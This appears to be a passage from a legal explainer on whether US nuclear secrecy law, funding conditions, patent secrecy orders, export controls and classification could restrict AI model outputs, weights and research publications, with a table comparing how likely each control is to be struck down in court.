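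The statutory definition probably covers a model's output if the output contains a workable weapon design that the government hasn't declassified. *The Progressive* case also suggests that a new combination of public facts can fall under the definition. Zhang and Henderson also see a high chance that a developer would be liable, but liability is harder to establish because the Act's criminal provision depends on what the person disclosing the data intended or had reason to believe.

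Zhang and Henderson think a court might infer "reason to believe" from the danger of the information, as they say Judge Warren did. They add that some developers have publicly warned that their models might soon pose nuclear risks. However, officials had twice told *The Progressive*'s editors that the article contained secret data and would help other countries. A developer with only a general worry about its models knows much less. If the Department of Energy identified a dangerous output and the company kept offering it, the company would be in nearly the same position as the magazine. The attorney general could then ask a court for an injunction, as the government did in 1979.

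How the law would treat a model's weights is even less certain. Zhang and Henderson suggest that an openly released model might be born secret if people could extract nuclear secrets from its weights. If the developer kept the weights private and could filter the outputs, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. But a filter can only stop the company from passing information on. It doesn't change whether that information meets the definition of Restricted Data. On a literal reading, the private weights would be Restricted Data too, and the company's staff might need security clearances to handle the model. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

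The Act might also displace state laws on the same subject. Zhang and Henderson give the example of SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed. The bill would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear and other weapons created with their models.

None of this would put general AI research under review, because a paper on a better optimizer is not data about atomic weapons, even if someone later uses the optimizer to train a model that can design such weapons.

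### Which controls are easiest to defend?

The government could try to restrict the optimizer paper through funding conditions, patent secrecy, export licences or classification. Its risk of losing in court varies greatly among them.

| Control | Authority today | Risk of losing in court | Effect on the optimizer paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding conditions | Yes, for federally funded work | Low if the terms are clear and limited to the project | Could delay it if a federal grant paid for the work |
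| Secrecy orders | Yes, for patent applications | Moderate for private inventors | Could block it if she applied for a patent |
| Export licences | Yes, for unpublished technology on the control list | Low for confidential transfers, high for open publication | None if she is free to publish it and does |
| Classification of private research | Only for nuclear information | High | Could block it only under a new law, and with strong evidence of harm |

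Funding conditions, such as those on biological research, are the legally safest way to impose review because a researcher can refuse the money. But the government can't attach whatever terms it likes. In 1991 a federal court struck down a clause in a National Institutes of Health contract that required Stanford researchers to get approval before publishing preliminary findings about an artificial heart device.

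Secrecy orders are more open to constitutional challenge when they apply to private inventors, because they forbid disclosure in advance. The government can reply that the inventor chose to apply for a patent and may claim compensation. It has also given courts fewer chances to rule on the constitutional question by lifting disputed orders, as it did for Davida and Nicolai.

Export licensing is legally safest when it covers a confidential transfer to a particular foreign recipient. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they imposed a prior restraint on privately developed cryptographic ideas. The current rules largely avoid that problem by excluding published work and fundamental research. If Congress removed those exclusions to control AI papers, the problem would return.

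If the government tried to classify private AI research, it would have no grant or patent application to help it overcome the constitutional problem. It could reduce its legal risk by getting companies to agree to review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writing before publication. AI companies that wanted government contracts or access to secret information might sign similar agreements covering their staff. A university researcher who had signed nothing would still be free to publish.
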